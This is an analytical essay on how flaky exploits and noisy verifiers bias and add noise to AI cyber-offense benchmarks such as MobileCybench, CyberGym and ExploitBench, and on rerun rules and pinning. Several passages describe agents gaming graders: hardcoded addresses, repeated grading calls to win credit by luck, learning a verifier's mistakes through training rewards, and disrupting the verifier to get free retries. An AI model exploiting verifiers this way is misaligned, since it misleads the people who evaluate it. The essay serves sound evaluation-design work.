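A benchmark score adds up the verdicts on many tasks, so flaky exploits can raise or lower it, and they make it vary from one grading to the next. Flakiness also affects which tasks get into the benchmark.

### Bias and noise in a single score

Suppose an agent has found valid exploits for some of a benchmark's tasks, and let pᵢ be the pass probability of its exploit for task i. If the verifier runs each exploit once, the expected score is the sum of these probabilities:

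E[S] = Σ pᵢ.

If the runs are independent, the variance of the score is

Var(S) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

A stable exploit adds one point to the expected score and no variance. An exploit that passes verification with probability p = 0.4 adds 0.4 points and a variance of 0.24.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent might find 50 exploits that always pass verification, 10 that each pass independently with probability 0.4, and none for the other 40 tasks. All 60 exploits are valid, but the agent's expected score is 50 + 4 = 54. The variance is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The chance that all 60 exploits pass is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000.

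Now suppose a second agent has exploits with the same pass probabilities. The difference between the two scores averages zero, but its variance is 4.8 and its standard deviation is about 2.2. The two equal agents score three or more points apart about a quarter of the time, and five or more apart about 4% of the time.

A larger benchmark reduces the noise but not the bias. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 percentage points, while the expected score is still 6 points below the share of tasks with a valid exploit.

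The variance formula also assumes that the runs don't share a cause of failure, such as machine load. Suppose the ten flaky exploits pass 70% of the time on an idle machine and 10% on a busy one, and the machine is busy during half of all grading sessions. The average p is still 0.4 and the expected score is still 54. But idle sessions average 57 and busy ones 51, so the standard deviation between sessions is about 3.2, twice the earlier figure. Rerunning the exploits within one session would miss most of this variation.

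The score should be 60 if the benchmark is meant to count the bugs an agent can trigger, and 54 if it is meant to predict how many attacks work on the first try. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on 13 Android apps, leans toward the second view. In tasks where the attacker works over the network, its instructions warn the agent that only a replay in a fresh environment counts. They tell the agent to log in again during the attack, look up identifiers that change at each start, and rerun the exploit from a clean state before submitting. An agent that ignores this advice and submits a fragile exploit has done the task badly.

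### False credit from unrelated crashes

Flaky crashes can also raise a score. An unrelated crash that occurs on each build with probability c passes a differential check with probability c(1 − c), which is never more than 25%. That limit holds only if the crash is equally likely on both builds. If the patch changes the program's memory layout so that the unrelated bug crashes only the vulnerable build, the probability of passing can reach 100%.

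In the earlier example, suppose the agent also submits files with stray crashes for 10 of the 40 tasks it couldn't solve, each with c = 0.3. Each file passes 21% of the time, which adds 2.1 points and brings the expected score to 56.1. The score is closer to 60 than before only because two errors partly cancel. The verifier rejects about six valid exploits and accepts about two worthless ones.

The chance of false credit also grows with the number of graded submissions. It would rise from 21% to 69% if a benchmark accepted any pass among five such files for the same task and the runs were independent. MobileCybench allows one submission per run.

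In an early version of the CyberGym paper, Wang and colleagues used broader scoring rules that counted two outcomes as success: a crash on the vulnerable build only, and any crash on the patched build, which they recorded separately as a "post-patch" vulnerability. Under those rules, a stray bug with c = 0.5 had a 25% chance of counting as a reproduction of the target bug, a 50% chance of counting as a post-patch find, and a 25% chance of not counting at all. The post-patch credit is reasonable because the patched program does have a bug, but any credit for reproducing the target is false. In those experiments, the best agent reproduced 11.9% of the target bugs and found post-patch bugs in another 2.2% of tasks.

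MobileCybench scores exploits with probes, programs that each check one security property, rather than by comparing two builds. Its verifier replays the exploit against a freshly started app on a simulated phone and then runs the probes. One probe, for example, reads the phone's location from a home-automation server and triggers if the exploit has changed it. If a probe triggers by mistake with probability r, a worthless exploit passes with probability r.

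To look for misfires, Zhang and colleagues replayed a do-nothing exploit in all 25 combinations of app and attack type. No probe triggered, but with only 25 runs, the average misfire rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence).

The agents' own runs set a tighter limit on the misfire rate. Of 500 runs, 124 triggered a probe and 317 submitted a working file that triggered no probe. The researchers later replayed the 124 successful exploits on vulnerable and patched builds for known bugs, and 120 gave different results on the two. Even if the other four were all misfires, the rate would be four in the 321 graded exploits with no confirmed bug, or about 1%. At least one of the four is better explained by its exploit reaching the same result through two separate flaws, so that no single patch stopped it.

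For six runs, MobileCybench also ran its probes before the exploit, and for most types of property it gave credit only if a probe did not trigger before the exploit but did trigger after it. This rule prevents false credit from faults that are always present. It does little about random faults, because a probe that misfires independently with probability r on each check still gives false credit with probability r(1 − r). At r = 0.02, that is 1.96% instead of 2%.

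### Flaky bugs drop out before scoring starts

Benchmark builders usually run a task's reference exploit before they accept the task. If they run it once and keep the task only if the exploit passes, a task whose exploit passes with probability p has probability p of being accepted. This check keeps all the stable bugs but removes most of the very flaky ones.

This changes the mix of bugs in the benchmark. Among the tasks that survive, the average pass probability of the reference exploits is

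E[p²] / E[p],

where the averages on the right are over all the candidates. If the candidates' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is 1/2, but the survivors' average is 2/3. Each further test shifts the mix again, since a task survives k independent tests with probability p^k.

The 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks that came from ARVO went through at least three such tests. Mei and colleagues took only reports that OSS-Fuzz had labeled "Reproducible", meaning that the input crashes the program every time. The bugs then had to pass ARVO's differential check and, later, CyberGym's own. The other 139 tasks came from newer OSS-Fuzz reports.

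If each stage ran the input only once, bugs would survive at these rates:

| Pass probability | Survives one test | Survives three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that ARVO leaves out flaws that don't cause a crash and race conditions that depend on a narrow window of time.

Filtering out flaky bugs can raise a score by several points, because agents also find these bugs harder. In Pu and colleagues' kernel experiment, the agent reproduced 49 of 76 ordinary bugs but only 7 of 24 races, or 56% overall. Suppose someone had first run a reference exploit once for each bug and dropped the bugs where it failed, and that the exploits for races succeeded with probability p = 0.3. About 7 of the 24 races would have remained, and the agent's expected score on the remaining 83 bugs would have been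 about 61%, only because the benchmark contained fewer of the bugs it struggles with.

Filtering is still a sensible choice for a benchmark that runs each exploit once, because a task whose reference exploit works one time in ten would mostly add noise. The drawback is that a high CyberGym score is evidence about stable crashes and provides little evidence about races.

The filter also tests only the reference exploit. An agent can trigger the same bug another way, for instance with a file that makes the program read uninitialized memory whose contents vary between runs. CyberGym's filters therefore reduce flakiness in agents' exploits but don't rule it out.

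### Separating the agent's randomness from the verifier's

Abdelnabi and colleagues want benchmarks to report the spread and the worst case over repeated runs of an agent, but those figures mix the agent's randomness with the verifier's. Two experiments can separate these two sources. As before, let P be the probability that the exploit the agent writes on a given attempt passes verification, and let q be the average of P over attempts at one task.

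1. **Rerun the stored exploits.** Keep every submitted file and run it again in a fresh copy of the same environment. The chance that a file passes the first time and fails the second is E[P(1 − P)], which is exactly the verification variance.
2. **Rerun the agent.** Start the agent again from nothing and run its new exploit once. The chance that the first attempt passes and the second fails is q(1 − q), which is the total variance.
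3. **Subtract.** The difference is Var(P), the agent variance.

Averaging each quantity over the tasks gives a figure for the whole benchmark. The first experiment only requires rerunning the files that passed, because a pass followed by a fail is as likely as a fail followed by a pass. Rerunning the failures is still useful because it can recover working exploits that a single run missed.

MobileCybench runs the second experiment on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues tested five agents, each a language model with a program that lets it run commands (OpenCode or Claude Code). An agent could attack an app through a malicious app on the same phone or over the network from an ordinary user's account, with or without the source code. There were 250 combinations of agent, app, attack route and source code access. Each agent tried each of its combinations twice, with two hours per attempt.

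| Agent | Both attempts triggered a probe | Only one did | At least one did | Average for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | 9 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 29% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 30% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 10 | 6 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 26% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 9 | 5 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 23% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16% |
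| All | 47 | 30 | 77 of 250 (31%) | 25% |

The benchmark's official rate counts a combination as a success if either attempt succeeds. GPT-5.6-Sol leads GPT-5.5 on that measure, but GPT-5.5 has the higher average for a single attempt. Neither lead means much, because Zhang and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two models in a paired significance test.

The verdict changed between the two attempts in 30 of the 250 combinations. If attempts had succeeded at random 25% of the time, regardless of the agent or the app, about 93 verdicts would have changed. So the outcome depended heavily on the task. On wallabag, an app for saving articles, 19 of the 20 combinations succeeded both times. On Nextcloud Talk, eight combinations succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded both times.

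These paired attempts measure the total variance, because each attempt produced a new exploit. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the changes to the agents and describe their scoring as deterministic. They didn't rerun each exploit many times to test this, but their replays on vulnerable and patched builds are a rough check. An exploit that gave different results on the two builds must have worked again on the vulnerable one. At least 120 of the 124 successful exploits therefore worked a second time.

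If the other four all failed because they were flaky, a pass was followed by a fail in 4 of the 500 runs, or 0.8%. When the agent made a fresh attempt, this happened about 6% of the time (half of 30, out of 250). On these figures, verification accounts for about an eighth of the total variance, and the agents account for the rest. Verification's share could be somewhat larger, because some apps had more than one known bug, which could give a flaky exploit several chances to work again.

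Repeat success also varied by type of attack. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeded in 20 of 22 cases over the network, but in only 27 of 41 with a malicious app. Zhang and colleagues explain that the timing and setup of attacks between apps vary from one written exploit to the next. Rerunning the saved malicious apps would show whether their timing also varies when the code stays the same.

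Some of the 30 changes had other causes. In a few cases, the model's provider blocked the agent partway through one attempt, or a change to the network settings between attempts opened a route that had been closed. In addition, 30 of the Opus 4.8 runs used an older version of Claude Code and 70 used a newer one. The three-step calculation would attribute all of these effects to the agent, so both attempts should use the same settings and software.

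A few verdicts changed even though the exploits had not. The researchers restored one success that an infrastructure fault had hidden and removed another after they made a probe stricter. They also regraded four runs with a 180-second limit because the exploits had hit the original 60-second limit.

The choice of apps affects MobileCybench's overall score far more than unstable verification does. Without source code, agents succeeded in 29% of combinations. Zhang and colleagues resampled the 13 apps to see how much that figure depends on the selection, and got a 95% interval of 14% to 46%.

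### Why errors matter more near the top

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 4% of valid exploits and never accepts a worthless one. The damage grows with the agent's skill:

| Tasks with a valid exploit | Reported score | Share of reported failures that are the verifier's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2% | 1% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 6% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 26% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 43% |

The verifier's mistakes account for a large share of a strong agent's reported failures. They matter less for a weak agent, which fails most tasks by itself and produces few valid exploits for the verifier to reject. The mistakes also make progress look smaller. If the verifier rejects 4% of valid exploits, an agent that improves from a true success rate of 90% to 95% halves its true failure rate, but its reported failure rate falls only from 13.6% to 8.8%.

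Infrastructure errors affect scores in the same way. MobileCybench counted seven runs with such errors as failures. At the agents' success rate of 25%, this probably removed fewer than two successes from the score, but if the rate had been 95%, it would have removed almost seven.

CyberGym has reached this range. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports scores of 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The gap between the first two is 1.8 points, or 27 tasks.

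Flaky verdicts alone probably can't explain a gap of that size. The gap would be only two standard deviations if two equally good agents each had exploits with p = 0.5 on about 370 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark. That much flakiness is hard to believe after three rounds of filtering.

Randomness in the agents could explain more of it. In Pu and colleagues' repeat experiment, 18% of verdicts changed between runs. If CyberGym verdicts changed at the same rate, the difference between the scores of two equally capable agents would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and a lead of 1.8 points would be weak evidence that one agent is better. The real standard deviation is probably lower, since the scores of agents that solve more than 80% of the tasks have less room to vary.

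Errors that repeat on every run are a bigger concern at this level, because neither rerunning the exploits nor rerunning the agent averages them out. The security vendor depthfirst attributes some of the remaining CyberGym failures to such errors, having found in its own research failures caused by limits of the test software, mismatched crash reports, and descriptions that disagreed with the patch or the reference exploit. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95%, about 75 tasks, may come more from tuning a system to the benchmark than from real skill.

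This is plausible, but depthfirst gives no counts or examples. It also has an interest in the matter, since it argues for moving to other benchmarks and has built one for its own use. Its list includes exploits that triggered a different bug, which a differential check should reject when the task names a particular one. An independent review of the tasks that every leading agent fails would show how many are impossible to pass.

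Not every benchmark has such a ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's set of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A perfect score is good evidence that every task can be passed, but weaker evidence that the exploits are reliable, because an agent that can retry during its session needs each exploit to work only once.

### Noisy verdicts as training rewards

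Developers can also use a verifier to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many exploits, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the choices behind the rewarded ones more likely. A wrong verdict therefore affects what the model learns.

In the simplest case, the verifier rejects a valid exploit with probability α and accepts a worthless one with probability β, whatever the task. If the model writes a valid exploit with probability V, its average reward is

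β + (1 − α − β)V.

The reward still increases with V, so training pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the slope is 0.75, so training needs about 1/0.75², or 1.8, times as many attempts for an equally clear signal.

Real verification errors depend on the bug, which causes more trouble than a uniform error rate would. A sound exploit for a race condition might earn a reward 30% of the time, while an equally sound exploit for an ordinary overflow earns one every time. If the model can choose which bug to attack, it will learn to avoid races. If it can't choose, the low reward is still useful, because the model can raise it by making the exploit more reliable. Zeng and colleagues' kernel experiments showed that reliability can often be improved a lot.

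Under a single differential check, a model that can influence how often an unrelated crash happens, for example by changing how much memory its file uses, would get the most reward from that crash by making it happen half the time. A stable exploit for the intended bug earns four times as much, so this incentive matters mainly on tasks where the model can't find that bug.

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reward those that did better than the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight exploits that differ only in their comments, and each passes with probability p = 0.5. In 99% of such groups, some pass and some fail, so training favors whatever comments the passing ones happened to contain. These random effects tend to cancel out over many groups, but they waste computing time and slow learning.

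Some methods also skip tasks on which every attempt gets the same reward, because they learn from differences in reward between attempts. This has the opposite effect to a benchmark's admission filter. A stable task drops out once the model solves it every time, but a flaky one keeps producing mixed results and looks like a task of medium difficulty. As the model improves, flaky tasks can make up a growing share of its training.

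If developers then score the model with the same verifier, the score can partly reflect what the model has learned about the verifier's mistakes. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn more generally that models tuned to a benchmark's format and environment may score higher without being more capable. A test set with a different verifier would expose part of the false gain, since a stray crash that passes one check by luck will often fail another.

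## How many times to rerun an exploit, and which rule to apply

The simplest remedy for a flaky verdict is to run the same exploit several times, but the verifier then needs a rule for turning several results into one. It can require at least one pass, a majority of passes, or a pass every time. Suppose an exploit passes each run with probability p, and the n runs are independent. At least one run passes with probability

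1 − (1 − p)^n,

and all of them pass with probability p^n. For a majority, add up the chances of every number of passes k above n/2:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With three runs, this comes to 3p² − 2p³.

| Pass probability | Runs | At least one passes | A majority passes | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
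| 0.1 | 9 | 61% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 3 | 88% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 9 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 39% |

If every run must pass, each extra run makes the test stricter. An exploit that works 90% of the time passes all three runs 73% of the time, but all nine runs only 39% of the time. A majority vote gives nearly the same verdict every time if the exploit's success rate is well away from 50%. At exactly 50%, the exploit has an even chance of passing, however many runs the verifier makes.

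The choice of rule should also account for false passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a worthless exploit in 2% of runs. Over three runs, the exploit gets credit 5.9% of the time if one pass is enough, 0.1% of the time under a majority vote, and 0.0008% of the time if all three must pass. Accepting a single pass therefore makes sense only when the verifier almost never passes a worthless exploit, for example because it checks for a fresh random secret.

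### How many runs are enough

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass, the chance of n failures in a row must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Pass probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

Nobody knows p in advance, so the equation is often more useful when solved for p. After n failures and no passes, the 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n. After a hundred failures, the limit is about 3%. After ten, the exact limit is 26%, while the approximation gives 30%.

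The same limit applies to tests of patches. Le, Shi and Xing ran each patched program ten times, which is much better than once, but if a PoC crashes the program only 20% of the time, a patch that does nothing still has an 11% chance of passing all ten runs.

A verifier that requires only one pass can stop at the first one, which takes two runs on average at p = 0.5. Worthless candidates take the longest because each uses every allowed run. With 29 one-minute runs per candidate, 1,000 worthless candidates take about 480 hours of machine time.

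A differential check needs enough runs on the patched build to reveal a crash as rare as the one seen on the vulnerable build. Suppose the verifier runs a file five times on each build and passes it if the vulnerable build crashes at least once and the patched build never does. A valid exploit with p = 0.5 passes 97% of the time. But an unrelated crash that happens in 10% of runs on either build passes 24% of the time, up from 9% with one run each. Five runs give the crash more chances to appear on the vulnerable build but are too few to make it likely on the patched one. Running the file 29 times on the patched build cuts the false passes to about 2%.

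These formulas assume that runs are independent, but runs on one busy machine may not be. Rerunning also can't reveal a change that affects every new run equally. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated 1,929 archived tests of AI-written code six times each, three times with four processor cores and three with a quarter of a core. Only two tests gave mixed results. For another 23, or 1.2%, the old verdict disagreed with all six new ones, so more reruns would not have explained the disagreement. The tests checked ordinary code, so the low rate of mixed results probably doesn't carry over to exploits that depend on thread timing or memory layout.

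### How ExploitBench grades a submission

ExploitBench, the set of 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, has one of the most detailed published rules for repeated runs. Its score has 16 parts, called flags, in five levels that go from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, to reading and writing memory, to running the attacker's own code.

When an agent submits a file, the verifier does the following:

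1. It runs the file 12 times: three rounds, each on the vulnerable and the fixed build in two configurations.
2. It changes the secret test values in each round. These include the object whose address the exploit must find, the memory position it must read, the address to which it must redirect the program, and a random name.
3. It credits a flag only if the file earns it in all three rounds.

To test whether an exploit can read memory, for instance, the verifier puts a random 32-bit number at a random position, and the exploit must return it. To test whether it can run code, the verifier supplies a name with 11 random characters, and the exploit must rename the program's main thread to match, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The results travel over a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass by printing the right answer.

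Lee and Brumley accept that this rule gives too little credit to flaky exploits. They chose it because an exploit for V8 shouldn't rely on fixed addresses, and because they want code execution to be reliable in the tested environment. They write in one sentence that rounds are "combined by union", which would normally mean that success in any round is enough, but they describe the stricter rule in the rest of the paper.

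After the experiments, Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs for signs of cheating and found 429 submissions with a hardcoded address. None earned credit for it. The main experiment had 1,107 runs (nine models, 41 bugs and three attempts), so the search seems to have covered a little over half. The changing values were probably the main reason these submissions failed, though Lee and Brumley credit the three-round rule. An address copied from an earlier run will usually be wrong in the first new round. The second and third rounds matter more for a guess with a fair chance of being right. Some of the 429 may not have been serious attempts, since the paper's example, 0x12345678, looks like a placeholder.

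### Does a fixed seed fix the verdict?

Lee and Brumley call their grading deterministic and write that the result "depends only on the submission and the seed". The seed is a number that determines each round's random values. The challenge and the comparison between the expected and actual answers are deterministic, but the program that runs in between may not be.

V8 compiles frequently used JavaScript functions on background threads while the script continues. The operating system schedules those threads, and the verifier's seed does not control when they run. Lee and Brumley mention V8's worker threads and note that compiler bugs depend on when a function switches from interpreted to compiled code. The benchmark also leaves address randomization on. Each evaluation has a 60-second limit, so a slow exploit that would otherwise succeed could fail on a busy machine.

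Many exploits may still give the same result every time. To find out, a tester would hold the seed fixed, run each credited file many times on idle and busy machines, and count how often the result changes. Lee and Brumley report no such test.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in a networked game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions from its experiments, and no verdict changed. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 0.25% of verdicts would change under the same conditions. Regrading on a different machine would show whether the verdicts depend on the hardware.

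Lee and Brumley recommend deterministic grading partly to avoid noise in training rewards. But requiring three passes doesn't remove the noise from a flaky exploit and can increase it. If an exploit succeeds in 80% of runs, the result of a single run has a variance of 0.16. The exploit passes all three rounds 51% of the time, so the variance of the three-round verdict is about 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no result.

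### Unlimited calls and permanent credit

An agent in ExploitBench can submit files for grading any number of times, and it keeps every flag it earns, even if the same file later fails. Lee and Brumley allow this so that agents can build and test the parts of an exploit separately, but this policy also weakens the three-round rule.

If an exploit earns a flag in each round with probability p, one grading call succeeds with probability p³. After m independent calls, the chance of credit is

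1 − (1 − p³)^m.

| Chance per round | One call | Ten calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 73% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The main score also combines the best results from three separate attempts at each bug. If an agent wrote an exploit with p = 0.5 in each attempt and submitted it ten times per attempt, it would earn credit 98% of the time. An attempt ends once the agent achieves code execution, so nobody tests that exploit again.

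Agents probably don't often resubmit an unchanged file on purpose. But an agent that keeps making small changes without fixing the cause of the unreliability also gets a new chance to pass with each call. The limit of 300 turns does little to prevent this, because the instructions encourage several tool calls per turn.

Fixing this would take little work. The benchmark could still allow unlimited calls for feedback, then grade one final file per flag in a fresh session. The containers and the public models' transcripts are available, so other researchers could try this on the published results.

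Across the 18 bugs for which Claude Mythos Preview achieved code execution, the paper reports a median of two successful attempts out of three. Each attempt produced a new exploit, though, so this figure includes variation in the agent's behavior.

The rule works much better against rare lucky guesses. Take an exploit that guesses one of 16 equally likely memory layouts. It passes all three rounds with probability (1/16)³, or 1 in 4,096, and even 50 calls give it only a 1.2% chance of credit. In *ExploitGym*, an agent can reset the target to a clean state and try again, and one success is enough. After 50 tries, the same guess has worked at least once with probability

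1 − (15/16)^50 ≈ 96%.

The same exploit would therefore almost always succeed on one benchmark and almost never on the other.

### Should an exploit that works only sometimes count?

One genuine success is enough to confirm that a bug exists, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often the exploit works. Ignoring unreliable exploits could be dangerous, because busy developers may put off bugs that seem hard to trigger, which gives attackers more time to use them.

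Measuring the threat to users is harder, because it depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt only closes one connection, the attacker can try again. If it crashes the kernel, the whole machine goes down, which may cut off the attacker's access and alert the owner.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, fails harmlessly with probability h, and otherwise ends the attack with probability c. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

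s + hs + h²s + … = s / (1 − h) = s / (s + c).

| Success per attempt | Harmless failure | Failure that ends the attack | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

All three exploits have p = 0.1, but the first is ten times as likely as the last to succeed eventually. To distinguish them, a verifier needs to record whether the target survived each failure, as well as the passes and failures themselves.

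Retrying matters even more when an exploit has several unreliable steps. If four steps each work half the time, the whole chain works once in 16 tries. If the attacker can safely repeat each step until it works, completing the chain takes eight attempts on average, counting every step. But if any failed step crashes the kernel, the attacker has a 1-in-16 chance of completing the chain before the first crash.

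Such claims can lead to disagreement, as in the comments on a kernelCTF write-up by the security company Calif. One reader quotes the write-up as saying that "retrying on failure" made the full chain possible. Another tried the exploit on a local machine and reported that it usually crashed the kernel, although the exploit's notes gave a success rate of 100%. The authors replied elsewhere. The comment doesn't show whether the exploit or the reader's setup caused the crashes, and both reports could be accurate for different machines.

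ExploitBench's strict rule tests an exploit against one exact build in one prepared environment, so it doesn't show how dangerous the exploit would be in practice. Lee and Brumley don't assess whether the exploit would still work if the attacker were unsure of the version or if the target's memory were in a different state, and they warn against reading their scores as real attack success rates.

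The most useful result to publish is the number of passes along with the number of runs, because readers can then apply whichever standard suits their purpose. For example, seven passes in 20 runs confirm the bug if the passes are genuine, and put the pass rate p between about 15% and 59% with 95% confidence.

### What competition rules require

Google's kernelCTF program treats reliability mostly as a bonus. In one version of the rules, Google offered a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit on its main target and added a $10,000 stability bonus for a success rate of 90%. An exploit that had to be given the kernel's randomized address couldn't get the bonus.

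Exploits against a separate target with experimental defenses had to succeed at least 70% of the time. One of those defenses places objects in memory at random, so an exploit could capture the flag once by luck without defeating the defense, but it would be unlikely to reach 70% that way.

The rules also allowed "a sane amount of re-runs" of the reliability test, which softens the 90% standard. Suppose each test runs the exploit ten times. An exploit with p = 0.8 would succeed at least nine times in 38% of tests. If the test were run three times and only the best result counted, the exploit would qualify 76% of the time. Requiring 90% success across all 30 runs would be stricter.

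For Google's similar V8 competition, Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* quotes a minimum success rate of 80% and an average running time under five minutes. A single ExploitBench grading call, which requires success in all three rounds, sets a similar but less sharp threshold. An exploit with a per-round success rate p of about 0.79 passes half the time, and one with p = 0.9 still fails more than a quarter of calls.

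The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition for systems that find and fix bugs automatically, required a submitted proof to "reliably reproduce the crash" (*AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide*, 2025). The rule didn't set a number of runs or a minimum success rate. A proof that the organizers couldn't reproduce earned no points and counted as an inaccurate submission.

Inaccurate submissions reduce a team's points for that challenge. If r is the share of its counted submissions that are accurate, the organizers multiply its points by

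1 − (1 − r)⁴.

For a team with three accurate submissions, the effect is small at first and then grows quickly:

| Failed submissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.938 |
| 9 | 0.684 |

Suppose those three submissions have earned 10 points. The team would lose about 0.04 points for a failed proof and gain at least 1 for a new successful one. If the organizers ran each proof once, the team would gain on average by submitting anything that worked more than about 4% of the time. If they required three successes out of three, the proof would have to work more than about a third of the time. Requiring repeated successes would therefore discourage a single flaky submission more than the penalty does, though the penalty is better at discouraging repeated attempts.

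AIxCC also had a practical reason to want reliable proofs, because it tested each patch against every team's proofs for the same bug.

### A third verdict: indeterminate

Sometimes a run provides no useful evidence about an exploit, for example because the target never started or the host killed it for using too much memory. Recording a failure would blame the exploit for a fault in the verifier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a separate verdict, "indeterminate", which calls for repeating the verification. The distinction is especially useful to an agent, which should revise its exploit after a failure but leave it unchanged after an indeterminate result, because a change might break something that already works.

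Jarmak supports this with figures on software builds, which come from Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*. GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests code automatically after each change. Ge and Zhang collected almost 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects and looked for ones that gave different results when someone reran the same code:

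| Stage | Builds |
|---|---|
| Rerun at least once | 155,488 |
| Rerun only because a project maintainer had to approve them | 102,878 |
| Remaining reruns | 52,610 |
| Had a job that both passed and failed | 35,634 |

The often-quoted figure of 68% is the last number divided by the one above it. The paper's abstract can be read as applying that figure to all 155,488 reruns, but only 23% of those were flaky by this test. Nor does it mean that 68% of failed builds are flaky, because developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect of being flaky. The known flaky builds were 0.7% of the total, and there were probably others that nobody reran.

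The number of affected projects also needs a correction. The abstract gives 1,055, which Jarmak repeats, but the main text gives 1,005. The stated share, 51.28% of 1,960, matches 1,005.

These builds give some idea of how many reruns a verifier might need. In 10,406 of the 35,634 flaky builds (29%), the first rerun didn't reveal the flakiness, and some builds took as many as 20 reruns. The most common causes were flaky tests, network problems and trouble obtaining dependencies, all of which also affect exploit verification. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to exploits, since few Java builds depend on memory layout.

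*Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that developers restarted 1.7% of builds on Travis CI. The service already used something like a third verdict, recording 18% of builds as "failed" and another 11% as "errored", which usually means something went wrong before the tests could run.

Rerunning a verification helps only if the fault is temporary. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a persistent fault in its test software, which ran every test without the inputs that some of them needed. As a result, 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the study's release check counted them all as failures of the software under test. Rerunning the tests would have given the same result, but the reference version's failure showed that the test software was at fault. An exploit verifier can run its reference exploit as a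 similar check. If the reference fails too, the verifier should report the submission's result as inconclusive.

A verifier should also keep faults separate from disagreements between valid runs. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) does this when testing AI models that simulate an environment. Each test normally produces four verdicts, one per setting, and the study counts a 2–2 split as "inconclusive" and a failed run as an "error". An exploit run that ends in an error should be repeated after someone fixes the cause. A split among valid runs is evidence that p is between 0 and 1, so calling it indeterminate would discard a useful result.

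Timeouts are the hardest to classify. *GameEngineBench* reran attempts lost to infrastructure faults but counted timeouts as failures. That is a reasonable rule for code that should finish on time. But an exploit for a denial-of-service bug may be meant to make the target hang, so a timeout could be a sign of success. If a harmless input run on the same machine also times out, the machine is probably at fault.

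If every indeterminate result allowed a retry without penalty, an agent could take advantage by submitting exploits that disrupt the verifier whenever they fail. A fixed limit on retries keeps this from continuing indefinitely. The verifier should also decide whether a run was valid using evidence the exploit can't influence, such as logs kept outside the target. AIxCC similarly didn't count errors on its own servers against a team's accuracy.

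A verifier that retries only failed runs can correct false failures but not false passes, so its errors will tend to raise the score. It should also check passing runs for infrastructure faults.

Some results may remain indeterminate after the last retry. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, fails 17 and has three indeterminate results, excluding those three gives a score of 82.5%, while counting them as failures gives 80%. Publishing the pass, fail and indeterminate counts lets readers work out that the score would have been between 80% and 83% if every verification had finished.

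## Pinning, snapshots and deterministic replay

Rerunning an exploit shows how unstable its verdict is. The other main remedy is to make the environment vary less by fixing the versions of installed software, restoring a saved copy of a running machine before each test, or controlling the order in which a program's threads run.

### Pinning ExploitBench layer by layer

Each ExploitBench task contains an old, vulnerable version of V8 and the tools to rebuild it. Lee and Brumley wanted a later rebuild to give the same software, so they pinned every changing input they had identified:

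| Layer | What they fixed | Drift it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | A Debian Linux image, named by its content hash | A tag that moves to a newer image |
| System packages | Packages from Debian's dated archive | Newer compilers and libraries on the ordinary server |
| Build date | One constant value | Timestamps that differ between builds |
| V8's build tools | The version from the experiment date | Tools that update themselves |
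| V8's components | The versions from the experiment date | Newer components that don't compile with old V8 or behave differently |

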